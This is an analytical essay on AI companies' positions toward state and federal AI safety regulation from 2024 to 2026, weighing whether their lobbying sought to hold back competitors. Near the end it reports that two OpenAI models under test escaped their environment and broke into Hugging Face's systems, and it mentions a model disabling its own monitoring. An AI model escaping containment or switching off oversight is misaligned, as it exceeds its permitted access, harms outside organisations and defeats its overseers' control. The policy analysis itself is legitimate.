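Companies had good reasons to worry about state regulation. By mid-March 2025, legislators in 48 states had introduced 893 AI bills, compared with 734 in all of 2024, according to figures Nguyen cites. Colorado had already passed a broad law on "high-risk" systems. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who teaches at Washington University in St. Louis, argues in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) that companies could face 50 different safety standards, each with its own reporting rules and agency. These requirements could affect businesses that only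 use AI as well as those that develop it.

The bill counts overstate the problem. Most bills never become law, and many of those counted by Nguyen's source had nothing to do with frontier safety. They covered subjects such as deepfakes and the use of AI in public utilities, and some promoted AI. States eventually passed few frontier safety laws, and those laws had much in common.

Adam Thierer, a fellow at the R Street Institute, told Congress that one or two large states could impose their rules on the whole country, because companies everywhere would have to meet the strictest standard. "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation", he said (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*). This is a serious democratic objection, since a voter in Ohio has no say over California's legislature.

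But Thierer's argument undercuts Roberts's. If every company follows California's rules because they are the strictest, each has one main rulebook rather than 50. A patchwork of state laws is a burden mostly when the laws conflict or require the same information in many different forms. OpenAI's later strategy of reverse federalism depends on states avoiding such conflicts.

A strict federal law would end the patchwork of state laws as well as a moratorium would. Roberts recognises that writing the federal law is harder than deciding to preempt, because Congress has to define AI and choose which state powers to leave alone. He suggests covering only frontier models, with or without federal standards. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, proposes that Congress override fairly narrow categories of state law over several years, as problems appear. Either approach could reduce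 conflicts between states without a ten-year ban on nearly all their AI laws.

### Would preemption protect the leading labs from competitors?

If AI companies called for licensing in 2023 to hold back competitors, we would not expect them to ask for preemption that covers every company, because it would save their rivals money too. Preemption could still favor the leading labs if companies had to accept federal testing to get it, since those labs may already be doing that testing.

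In the invented example below, state laws cost each company $10 million a year. An established lab also spends $4 million a year on voluntary federal testing, which a newcomer has not yet started.

| Rule (illustrative yearly costs, in millions of dollars) | Established lab | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| State laws apply to both | 14 | 10 |
| Preemption for everyone | 4 | 0 |
| Preemption only for companies that accept testing | 4 | 4 |
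| The same, but the newcomer cannot get tested | 4 | 10 |
| State laws apply to large developers only | 14 | 0 |

Making preemption conditional on testing saves the established lab $10 million and the newcomer $6 million. Because the newcomer's costs fall too, this is not a case of raising rivals' costs as Salop and Scheffman described it. The newcomer has a real problem only if it can't get tested, for example because the federal body has too few staff or favours companies it knows. Even then its own costs don't rise, but it has to compete with a lab whose costs have fallen.

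OpenAI would have entered such a scheme with a head start. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, announced on 29 August 2024. The California Senate passed SB 1047 the same day. Dickinson warns that large technology companies often promote standards based on their own internal practices, knowing that rivals with fewer resources will struggle to meet them. Lehane did propose to include start-ups and give them a protected space for trying out new products. The scheme would therefore have been formally open to them, but their ability to take part would have depended on the government's capacity and the cost of participation.

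The last row of the table matters most for frontier safety laws, because both SB 1047 and SB 53 put their main burden on large developers. Preempting such a law benefits OpenAI and other large developers by relieving them of a burden their smaller rivals never had, but it does not keep start-ups out of the market.

Another part of the March submission is better evidence that OpenAI wanted protection from competition. Lehane suggested that security rules for data centres in allied countries could ban Chinese equipment and Chinese models that threatened privacy or security. He had real security concerns, including the Chinese government's access to user data. But a ban would also have removed competitors from a large market, including foreign rivals that an American licence could not have stopped. OpenAI could therefore seek protection from Chinese companies while asking for fewer rules at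 home.

### Capture by weaker rules

Preemption fits better under the broader definition of capture that Wei and colleagues use, or under Moss and Carpenter's "corrosive capture", because neither requires harm to a competitor.

Birhane and colleagues try to show how such influence works by sorting it into 27 mechanisms, including lobbying, private meetings and the movement of staff between government and industry. One justification they record, "inconsistent rules", is close to the case against a patchwork of state laws. It appeared in 7 of the 100 articles they examined, while complaints that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16.

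These figures reflect news coverage more than how often companies use each argument. The researchers found lobbying in 40 per cent of the 25 articles drawn from their own collection, but in only 3 per cent of the 75 Reuters articles. The Reuters sample ends in March 2025, before the fight over the moratorium. Two people read each article, and at first they identified exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 cases and no mechanism in common in 35. They settled the differences by discussion. The bigger problem for judging preemption is that the study treats a complaint about inconsistent rules as a justification for capture, when the complaint may be correct.

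The account in Yew and Judge's *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) fits OpenAI's March proposal more closely. It builds on a 2003 article in which the legal scholar Tim Wu distinguished two ways to reduce the burden of law. A company can design its technology to avoid an existing rule, or it can influence what the rule will be. Wu thought of the second mainly as lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that safety work can also influence rules, by persuading officials that voluntary standards are enough.

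AI companies present their evaluations as rigorous enough to show when a model needs stronger safeguards. They also say that the science of evaluation is still young, so governments should fund more research and avoid strict laws. OpenAI called the practice "nascent" in 2023, and Anthropic made the same point when it commented on SB 1047. These claims are in tension, because tests that are too immature to support a law are also a poor reason to do without one.

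This criticism applies directly to Lehane's proposed bargain, in which companies would have received an exemption from state law in exchange for testing. Yew and Judge also note that Britain's AI Safety Institute often keeps its results private and does not reveal whether companies acted on them. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires public reports, so outsiders can compare what a company promised with what it did.

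Yew and Judge's method is conceptual, however. They interpret company statements and policy documents but collect no data on whether evaluations changed any law. They usually use "preemption" to mean heading off regulation in advance, rather than federal law overriding state law. They do not claim that the tests are useless, but their theory makes almost any safety work look suspicious, because a company that tests its models may be preventing harm, preventing regulation, or both. Anthropic is a difficult case because it argued that evaluation was too immature for prescriptive law, yet eventually judged SB 1047 probably beneficial.

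OpenAI's proposal is more suspicious than ordinary testing because Lehane explicitly asked for legal relief in return.

Even so, the record does not prove capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. The Senate rejected the moratorium, and California passed SB 53 despite OpenAI's request for substitution. The December order moved federal policy towards what the companies had asked for, but Trump had promised to remove barriers to AI before OpenAI sent its proposals, so the company may have had little influence on the order. Anyone alleging capture would also have to show that the state laws served the public better than having none. That is easier to show for SB 53's modest disclosure rules than for all 893 bills.

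The March request is evidence against the moat reading of what OpenAI wanted from state regulation in 2025. It fits the strategic reading better, because that reading predicts support for preemption without a binding replacement. "Deregulation" describes only part of what Lehane proposed. He wanted fewer state rules for American developers, but also wanted the federal government to give them intelligence, contracts and legal protection, and to restrict their Chinese competitors abroad.

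## Which companies supported regulation and which opposed it

OpenAI's record alone can't show whether costly rules would have protected the company, because its business, politics and stated beliefs all changed over the same two years. Its competitors faced the same bills at the same time, so their positions provide a second test. If large developers want costly rules to keep out competitors, the richest should support them most, because they can most easily afford to comply, but between 2024 and 2026 the pattern was closer to the opposite.

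### The record, company by company

The table below uses each company's own statements where it made any, and notes where a company stayed silent or lobbied through trade associations. Much of it comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety and tracks their positions on legislation. The later bills are New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and a pending Massachusetts proposal for outside testing every four months. Google, Microsoft and Meta come first because they are by far the richest.

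| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | Ten-year moratorium on state laws (2025) | SB 53 (2025) | Later frontier bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Opposed unless amended | Had asked for preemption in March; lobbyists acting for it also sought preemption | Silent; trade association opposed | New York, Illinois: trade associations opposed. Massachusetts: at odds with Anthropic |
| Microsoft | Sent lawmakers a letter; reported as opposed | A lobbying priority | No known statement | New York: trade association opposed |
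| Meta | Opposed | A lobbying priority | Silent until it passed, then called it a step in the right direction | New York, Illinois: trade associations opposed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Wanted one federal approach; no clear endorsement | No public stance on the bill; asked for other safety commitments to count instead | Illinois: endorsed. Massachusetts: prefers yearly audits |
| xAI | Supported, in a post by Elon Musk | Silent | Silent | New York, Illinois: silent |
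| Anthropic | Conditional, then mildly favourable | Opposed | Endorsed | Illinois: endorsed. Massachusetts: supports |

Meta, Microsoft and Google all sent lawmakers long letters opposing SB 1047, according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024). The article reports that Google claimed the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and that Meta claimed it would deter innovation. But around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta backed the bill in a joint statement, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

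By 2025, Google and Meta were letting trade associations voice more of the public opposition. Google took no public position on SB 53, but TechNet, which represents it, objected that the bill was too broad and might expose trade secrets. An analysis for the California State Assembly listed TechNet as opposed unless amended, while the Future of Life Institute recorded it as opposed outright. In Illinois, the Chamber of Progress campaigned against SB 315. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* notes that the group's partners include Google and Andreessen Horowitz, the firm whose co-founder had accused big AI companies of wanting a cartel. An association's position is weaker evidence than a company's own because members can disagree with it, although a member that supports a bill can say so publicly.

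xAI is hard to place. Musk called for oversight of AI in 2014, long before he founded the company, so its commercial interests can't be the whole explanation for his support of SB 1047. But xAI has taken no public position on the later bills, and it received a failing grade in the 2026 index, whose reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

None of these companies was campaigning for strong regulation in 2025. No American legislature was close to passing any that September, and every US frontier company opposed it to some degree. They differed over weaker rules and over whether Congress should override state laws without an adequate federal framework. Only Anthropic opposed such an override. The companies' own policy proposals were mostly about infrastructure, government use of AI and, sometimes, export controls. Even Anthropic broadly opposed rules that went beyond transparency,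 and its head of policy, Jack Clark, criticised the RAISE Act. SB 53 and the RAISE Act may have been too weak to reduce the danger much, though some experts were more hopeful.

The companies with the most money to spend on compliance were the least willing to accept even modest rules. But six companies are a small sample, and they differ in more than wealth. Meta had more to fear from SB 1047 because it publishes its models. Anthropic's founders built the company around safety, so its staff and customers may expect it to support regulation.

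### Anthropic's two letters on SB 1047

On 23 July 2024, Anthropic told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not initially support SB 1047 as written, but would if legislators made all the changes it proposed (Anthropic, 2024).

The main change Anthropic wanted was to limit when the state could punish a company. Under its proposal, every developer of a model costing more than $100 million would have to publish a safety plan, but each company would decide what went into it. The state could act before harm occurred only if a company failed to publish or follow its plan, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe happened, a court would consider the quality of the plan in deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices. It said its own leaders had spent months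 drafting a safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product.

Anthropic also wanted to scrap a proposed state agency for frontier models, extend the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days, and remove contractors from the whistleblower protections. It proposed a higher threshold for companies that fine-tune other developers' models, and wanted officials to be able to raise the general threshold later so that the law covered fewer models. Both threshold changes would have helped smaller developers. Anthropic's request to delete an early version's requirement for uniform pricing of computing power and AI models fits a motive of limiting competition better, because uniform pricing might have helped small buyers.

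Anthropic asked for a much weaker bill, but it named a version it would accept, which OpenAI did not do in Kwon's letter.

Legislators made about half the changes. On 21 August, the same day that Kwon wrote to Wiener, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom. In this second letter, Anthropic (2024) said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this". Amodei still disliked the short reporting deadline, the breadth of the whistleblower protections and the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred, but he thought the burdens were probably manageable.

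Amodei also addressed Kwon's argument. He accepted that the federal government might in theory be best placed to handle national security risks, but doubted that Congress would act in time. He suggested that California could meanwhile draw on federal expertise through guidance from the US AI Safety Institute.

The blog Astral Codex Ten counts Anthropic as having supported the bill. That is a little generous, since Amodei did not ask Newsom to sign it. Someone who thinks a bill is only slightly better than nothing may reasonably prefer to wait for a better one, and a governor could have read Amodei's letter and still felt justified in vetoing the bill.

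### Anthropic from the moratorium to its own federal bill

In 2025 Anthropic supported regulation more firmly than before, though the rules it supported were weaker. It opposed the moratorium on state AI laws in May and endorsed SB 53 in September, before the legislature had passed it. In its endorsement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill. It also wrote that the federal government could best deal with frontier safety, but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington acted. The Future of Life Institute calls this a departure from Anthropic's earlier preference for state regulation, but Amodei had made nearly the same argument to Newsom a year earlier.

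Anthropic supported SB 53, which closely resembled its own suggestions and mostly required what it already did. The law generally gave companies 15 days to report serious incidents, the deadline Anthropic had wanted in SB 1047, and left them to write their own safety frameworks, as Anthropic had proposed.

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate passed a measure that would make AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue hire independent evaluators to assess their models for catastrophic risk. CFi.CN's *马州AI严审令OpenAI不满 Anthropic大力支持* (2026), a brief on a Chinese financial news site, reports that evaluations would take place every 120 days and that developers would have to publish the results, though the state could not use them to halt development. Anthropic supports the measure, arguing that companies should not be the only judges of their own safety. The Information's *Anthropic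 Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes its disagreement with the other large companies.

The proposal may never become law. The Senate put it into an economic development bill, but the House version of the bill doesn't include it (Mendelsohn 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). In early December the two chambers were still negotiating, with a deadline of 5 January.

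Anthropic has also spent money on politics, announcing a $20 million donation in early 2026 to Public First Action, a group that favours AI safeguards and planned to back 30 to 50 candidates from both parties. Leading the Future, the super PAC backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, had raised more than $125 million, of which it had spent almost $16 million by May. Lehane says that OpenAI itself does not directly fund super PACs, whereas Anthropic's donation came from the company. Anthropic employees separately gave more than $64,000 to candidates and political committees in Massachusetts while lawmakers were considering new AI rules, according to *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* (Beale, 2026). Those donations, like Brockman's, do not establish the company's position.

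*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy statements of five companies. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic was proposing a new agency, close to the one Altman called for in 2023, that could test frontier models and block a release that posed "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". It would accept federal preemption only if the federal law was at least as strong as its own proposal. Google wanted developers to certify their own models to an industry-funded body under government supervision. Meta rejected all reviews before release, warning that even a month's delay could make America lose its lead. Pielemeier and colleagues list Microsoft as a supporter of licensing based on its 2023 blueprint, but Smith had since spoken against pre-approval.

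Anthropic was more cautious in the bill it drafted privately. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (October 2026) reported that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A regulator might be able to show that a model poses a significant risk long before it can show that a disaster is imminent. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic promised to revise it.

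### David Sacks's accusation

On 14 October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, President Trump's AI adviser, the venture capitalist David Sacks, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Replying to a post by Clark, he also said Anthropic was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups, as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025).

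Clark found the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. Amodei (2025) replied at greater length a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. Much of his reply aimed to show that Anthropic was on good terms with the government. He mentioned a $200 million defence agreement and said the moratorium was the only amendment in Trump's tax and spending bill that Anthropic had opposed, because it offered no federal alternative.

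Amodei made two arguments against the accusation. First, SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and Anthropic had supported that exemption and proposed an early version of it. Second, tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, so it would make no sense for Anthropic to harm them.

The second argument applies to only some start-ups. A company that builds a legal research tool on Anthropic's models is a customer, but Anthropic could gain from holding back a competitor that is training a model to replace them. The exemption is a better answer because it covers competitors too, at least until they grow large.

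Sacks's claim that Anthropic was responsible for the "frenzy" is weak. Many of that year's state AI bills had nothing to do with frontier safety. Anthropic was SB 53's most prominent supporter in the industry, a much smaller role than that of the three advocacy groups that sponsored the bill.

LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman publicly defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Astral Codex Ten had named him among the influential opponents of SB 1047, so he was not simply siding with people who wanted more regulation.

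### Does Anthropic's support show that it wanted a moat?

The state laws Anthropic supported would do little to keep start-ups out of the market. SB 315, for instance, applies to perhaps a dozen companies, according to the law firm Akerman, and Anthropic is one of them.

SB 53 could still put a challenger that has just outgrown the exemption at a disadvantage. Suppose compliance costs $2 million a year. A company with $500 million in revenue would pay 0.4 per cent of it, while Anthropic, with annualised revenue of $7 billion in October 2025, would pay about 0.03 per cent. The challenger's burden would be 14 times heavier relative to revenue, but still too small to stop it from competing. Google would likewise pay a smaller share than Anthropic, since its revenue is far larger.

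A more plausible suspicion is that Anthropic wanted to burden its large rivals. In his 2024 letter, Amodei complained that some companies had no safety plan and that others were vague about theirs. A law requiring such plans would make those companies catch up, while Anthropic had already done most of the work. A former congressional staffer described this advantage to Wei and colleagues. But a company that sincerely believed in safety plans would want the same law, partly because its own precautions put it at a disadvantage against careless rivals. So we can't tell from Anthropic's support for SB 53 which motive mattered more.

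Support for rules that go beyond a company's existing practice is better evidence of sincerity. Outside evaluation every four months would burden Anthropic, and an agency able to block its models would burden it more. Anthropic's change of position also has a better explanation than Altman's. In August 2024 Amodei wrote that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once companies knew more about what worked, and Anthropic asked for a stronger regulator about two years later.

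The leaked draft also gives reason for doubt, because it was narrower than Anthropic's public proposal, as the strategic reading predicts when legislation gets closer. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. A company might reasonably refuse to stop while others carry on, but by refusing it gives up one of the clearest ways to show that it puts safety before profit.

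The best test of whether Anthropic wants protection from competitors is its position on Chinese AI and downloadable models. Amodei has argued against selling advanced American chips to China. Withholding them would slow some of Anthropic's rivals, but his security argument may be right, and Anthropic has also given up revenue by restricting sales to companies under Chinese control. In July 2026, 25 companies signed a letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic did not sign, and critics accused it of quietly lobbying to restrict such models. Amodei replied that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic*. His denial does not rule out support for milder restrictions, but substantiating the accusation would require evidence of what Anthropic asked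 officials to do.

### Does the larger companies' opposition show there was no moat?

To Astral Codex Ten, the opposition of OpenAI, Meta and Google proved "exactly wrong" the critics who had called SB 1047 a capture scheme.

The three companies' opposition to SB 1047 refutes the claim that they were behind the bill, but a company can oppose a rule that gives it some protection from competitors. If the bill had protected $30 million of Google's profits from competitors but cost Google $50 million in compliance and delay, Google would still have opposed it.

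Some companies are also already protected from competition. Google and Microsoft own vast data centres that a start-up cannot easily match, whether or not the law requires an audit. They would gain little from a second barrier and have a lot to lose from an official who can inspect their models. Google's objections went beyond the details of one bill. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Google wrote in its 2025 advice to the White House that governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of AI models. The passage was about foreign regulation, but a company that hoped to profit from licensing seems unlikely to have written it.

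### Reverse regulatory capture

An industry can defeat a rule by claiming that the rule would serve the industry, a tactic called "reverse regulatory capture." It works best on people who distrust large companies. Someone who would ignore Google's objections to regulation may listen to a warning that Google is writing the rules.

The AI Alliance asked for a veto of SB 1047, arguing in part that the bill would limit start-ups' access to advanced models and increase reliance on proprietary systems. Although the alliance was defending small developers against big ones, the Future of Life Institute lists it among the groups through which Meta, one of the world's richest companies, opposed the RAISE Act. The alliance's argument may still have been correct, because many start-ups do build on Meta's models, but a veto was also in Meta's interest.

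Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, has accused some large companies of exaggerating the danger of AI to win rules that would lock out smaller competitors. Mistral is one of those competitors, so he may be well informed. But Mistral would also benefit from lighter rules, and it helped persuade the French government to oppose parts of the EU's AI Act.

Companies that ask for rules and companies that ask to be left alone deserve equal suspicion. It helps to check what people said before they had money at stake, whether their views changed when their interests did, and how they react when legislators address their complaint. A critic mainly worried about start-ups should become less hostile to a bill once it exempts them. Sacks attacked Anthropic's role in state regulation two weeks after California enacted a law with a $500 million exemption, which suggests that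 protecting small companies was not his only concern. He may have been thinking of the many broader state bills, but Anthropic had little to do with those.

The accusation that critics of regulation are lobbying for deregulation is as easy to abuse as the charge of regulatory capture. A company that does want regulation to keep out competitors could use it to dismiss every critic. Venture capitalists profit when the start-ups they fund face fewer rules, but they also have good reason to notice when a rule would shut those start-ups out.

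## OpenAI's return to mandatory rules in 2026

OpenAI took no public position on SB 53 while California's legislature was considering it in 2025. In 2026 it endorsed a stricter law in Illinois and asked Congress for compulsory government testing. By September 2026 Lehane was writing that AI's growing role in AI research "demands more than voluntary commitments". But OpenAI did not ask for the licence that Altman had proposed in 2023.

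### Illinois, New York and reverse federalism

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. From 2028, the law will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which no state had required before, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is milder. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

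OpenAI backed both laws as part of its campaign for reverse federalism. In July, Lehane argued that agreement among the biggest states should make it easier to establish a federal standard. He said California had set the disclosure rules, New York had shown that a second state could adopt them, and Illinois had added independent checks on what companies disclose.

Lehane was now encouraging states to pass laws on frontier safety. This was a big change from March 2025, when he had treated such laws as something the federal government should protect companies from.

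The states agreed on less than Lehane suggested, though. He listed independent audits among the core elements all three had agreed on, but only Illinois requires a yearly audit. He also warned states against "mission creep", meaning managing major national security risks or conducting highly technical model reviews. Kwon had made much the same argument against SB 1047. OpenAI was therefore willing to let states make companies publish their safety plans and hire auditors, but still wanted any government testing to be federal.

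*AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) contrasts reverse federalism with the super PAC that Brockman helps fund, which campaigns against state AI rules. OpenAI seems to care about the content of the rules as well as the venue. The Next Web notes that the company had not commented on the Florida attorney general's proposal for criminal sanctions, including a power to suspend an AI company from operating in the state.

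### The June blueprint

OpenAI set out its federal plan in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, dated 2 June 2026. The White House had issued an executive order on advanced AI the day before, and Altman met congressional leaders that week, as the Institute for Security and Technology notes. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were about to release a draft of the Great American AI Act. OpenAI's announcement, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), called this "an important moment to seize".

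Much of the blueprint would turn the state laws into federal ones. Developers would have to test their models for severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and explain why any remaining risk was acceptable. They would also have to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers, secure unreleased models against theft and hire an independent auditor every year.

They would also report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". That wording did not cover models that developers are still testing, which can also do serious damage, as OpenAI learned the next month.

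OpenAI opposed "blanket safe harbors" from liability for severe harms. This looks like a real concession, since the company had asked for liability protections in March 2025, but the blueprint gives only the principle. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that liability is what would give the other duties consequences, and that legislators would have to work out the liability standard themselves.

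The most important proposal would require developers to let CAISI test the most capable models before releasing them to the public. CAISI would assess what each model can do and how well its safeguards work, then recommend improvements. The developer would have to publish the findings and say how it had responded.

Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI's role would be to evaluate and advise, "not to approve or block deployments". A lab that received an alarming report from CAISI could publish the report, explain why it disagreed and release the model the same day. This is in some tension with the blueprint's earlier statement that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI innovation.

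Publicity would still put some pressure on the developer. Customers might avoid a model with a bad report, and a court might later ask why the developer had ignored a warning. The legal risk would matter a good deal if Congress wrote a strong liability rule, but very little otherwise.

OpenAI also wanted a statutory deadline for CAISI's evaluations. If CAISI missed it because of a shortage of staff, hardware or anything else, the developer could release the model without penalty. Suppose five labs each submit four models a year for evaluation, and CAISI can finish only 12 evaluations on time. The other eight models could then be released before the government had finished testing them. A deadline is reasonable, since an inefficient agency without one could hold up a model for months. But OpenAI did not say what should happen if the developer caused the delay, for instance by handing over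 a model late. Evaluations would also become compulsory only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity.

The evaluation would apply only to public release. For models that labs use internally, OpenAI proposed that private organisations certified by CAISI carry out separate, regular assessments. These would also track progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors. The Institute for Security and Technology questions the choice of private assessors because a government team, with only about five frontier labs to check, might be faster and more independent.

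Finally, once the federal framework was in place, Congress would override state laws on the same frontier safety risks. States could still regulate other subjects, such as the protection of young people and the environmental effects of data centres. This override would be much narrower than the 2025 moratorium and, unlike OpenAI's March 2025 request, would come with binding federal rules.

Congress can override state laws on the day a bill takes effect, but CAISI would need years to develop tests and certify assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology warns of a gap in which the state laws no longer apply and the federal system does not yet work. OpenAI's phrase "in place" could mean that Congress has passed the framework or that CAISI is running it. A careful drafter would choose the second meaning and keep the state laws in force until the first evaluations were under way.

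### Between voluntary testing and a licence

The blueprint combines disclosure, audits and mandatory evaluation without a veto. It is stricter than the voluntary partnership OpenAI wanted in 2025 and much looser than a licence.

| Subject | Altman's spoken proposal, May 2023 | OpenAI's request, March 2025 | Blueprint, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing | Tests that a model must pass | Voluntary | Compulsory once CAISI is ready |
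| Who decides on release | A licensing agency | The developer | The developer |
| Outside audits | Required | None required | Required every year |
| State laws on frontier safety | Not part of the proposal | Overridden, with no binding replacement | Overridden once a federal framework is in place |

In the earlier invented example of a licence in 2025, the two largest costs were delay, at $800 million, and lost discretion, at $300 million. The blueprint includes no veto, so lost discretion would cost roughly nothing. Delay might cost only $100 million if the deadline let CAISI work alongside the company's own testers. Adding $150 million for compliance brings the total to $250 million.

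If the rule still protected 10 per cent of the $4 billion of profit at risk from rivals, it would be worth $400 million and leave the company $150 million better off. But a test that cannot stop a release probably deters fewer rivals than a licence. The company would break even if the rule protected 6.25 per cent of that profit, and would lose $50 million at 5 per cent.

So a company that would have opposed a licence in 2025 could still support the blueprint, either because it would profit from it or because it would lose little by it. OpenAI's support for the blueprint is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than support for a licence would have been.

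Under one clause of OpenAI's proposal, federal agencies could use frontier AI systems only if the systems had undergone a recognised safety evaluation, and in sensitive settings the same condition would apply to buying products built on them. This clause could increase OpenAI's sales more than the evaluation itself. There is a good security case for it, but it would also exclude a Chinese developer that never submitted its models for evaluation. OpenAI paired the idea with stronger controls on exporting advanced chips. As in 2025, its clearest requests for protection from competitors concerned foreign ones.

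### The August request to strengthen SB 53

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's AI law, SB 53, did not require OpenAI to disclose the incident, but it did so voluntarily. According to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI asked the state on 21 August to close this gap, becoming the first major lab to call for changes to the law.

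OpenAI wanted SB 53 to cover models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor them for serious incidents and strengthen their own cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This definition would cover a repeat of the Hugging Face break-in, but it might not cover a model that switched off its own monitoring without accessing anyone else's systems. Such behaviour could be an earlier sign of the same danger.

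This is some of the better evidence that OpenAI was sincere in 2026. The company had just had the kind of incident it wanted the law to cover, and it could expect more embarrassing reports if the law changed. It also went beyond its own blueprint, whose reporting rule for deployed models would probably have missed the incident too.

But OpenAI had already paid for much of what it wanted the law to require. It said that tighter safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A rule that imposed similar costs and delays on competitors would therefore have helped OpenAI, whether or not that was its purpose.

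### Did OpenAI support SB 53?

Lehane wrote in September that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53. But Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI lobbied against the bill in 2025, and Constantin and The Next Web both write that the company once opposed it.

Neither version quite describes OpenAI's public position. In his August 2025 letter to Newsom, Lehane asked California to accept compliance with other frameworks in place of compliance with its own rules. When OpenAI published the letter as *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, the company warned against creating a "CEQA for AI innovation", referring to the 1970 environmental law that many people blame for making it harder to build homes in California. The letter clearly did not support SB 53, but it did not ask for the bill's defeat either.

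OpenAI welcomed SB 53 after Newsom signed it into law. *OpenAI Calls For California To Strengthen Its AI Safety Laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company said it supported the law and wanted legislators to amend it. Saying that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53 is therefore true of the signed law, but misleading about the company's position on the bill. "Lobbied against" may accurately describe private meetings, but the public record shows that OpenAI tried to weaken what the bill would require of it.

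The difference matters because a company can help a bill pass by supporting it, but gives up much less by supporting a law that already exists. Lehane was more candid about the four California bills he endorsed in September. He acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them, and said it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities.

### The September proposals

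On 9 September, Lehane called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. Most of the federal programme came from the June blueprint. He added that developers should have to show that their safeguards work and to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour, in which a model pursues a goal in ways its developers did not intend. He also wanted companies to notify any organisation whose systems their models had broken into during development or testing.

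Lehane went further than before on slowing AI development. He wrote that governments should set shared safety standards for when development should slow or stop, and that OpenAI would prioritize meeting them over faster progress. He did not propose an agency with the power to order a stop. He said OpenAI would work with other labs on voluntary standards in the meantime.

The four state bills would require less of OpenAI than the announcement might suggest. SB 813 creates a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. AB 1864 requires companies that sell synthetic DNA, or machines for making it, to follow federal screening standards. Only SB 1119, which requires age checks, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots used by children, would put substantial duties on a company like OpenAI, and it does not address frontier safety.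 The legislature had already passed all four bills, so OpenAI's support could affect only the governor's decision.

News coverage made the federal proposal sound stricter than it was. The Next Web lists mandatory "alignment-evaluation gates before deployment" among OpenAI's requests to Congress. Lehane described such a gate, but it was one OpenAI had introduced for its own Astra model, which had to pass an alignment evaluation before the company used it more widely internally. He did not ask Congress to impose the gate on anyone.

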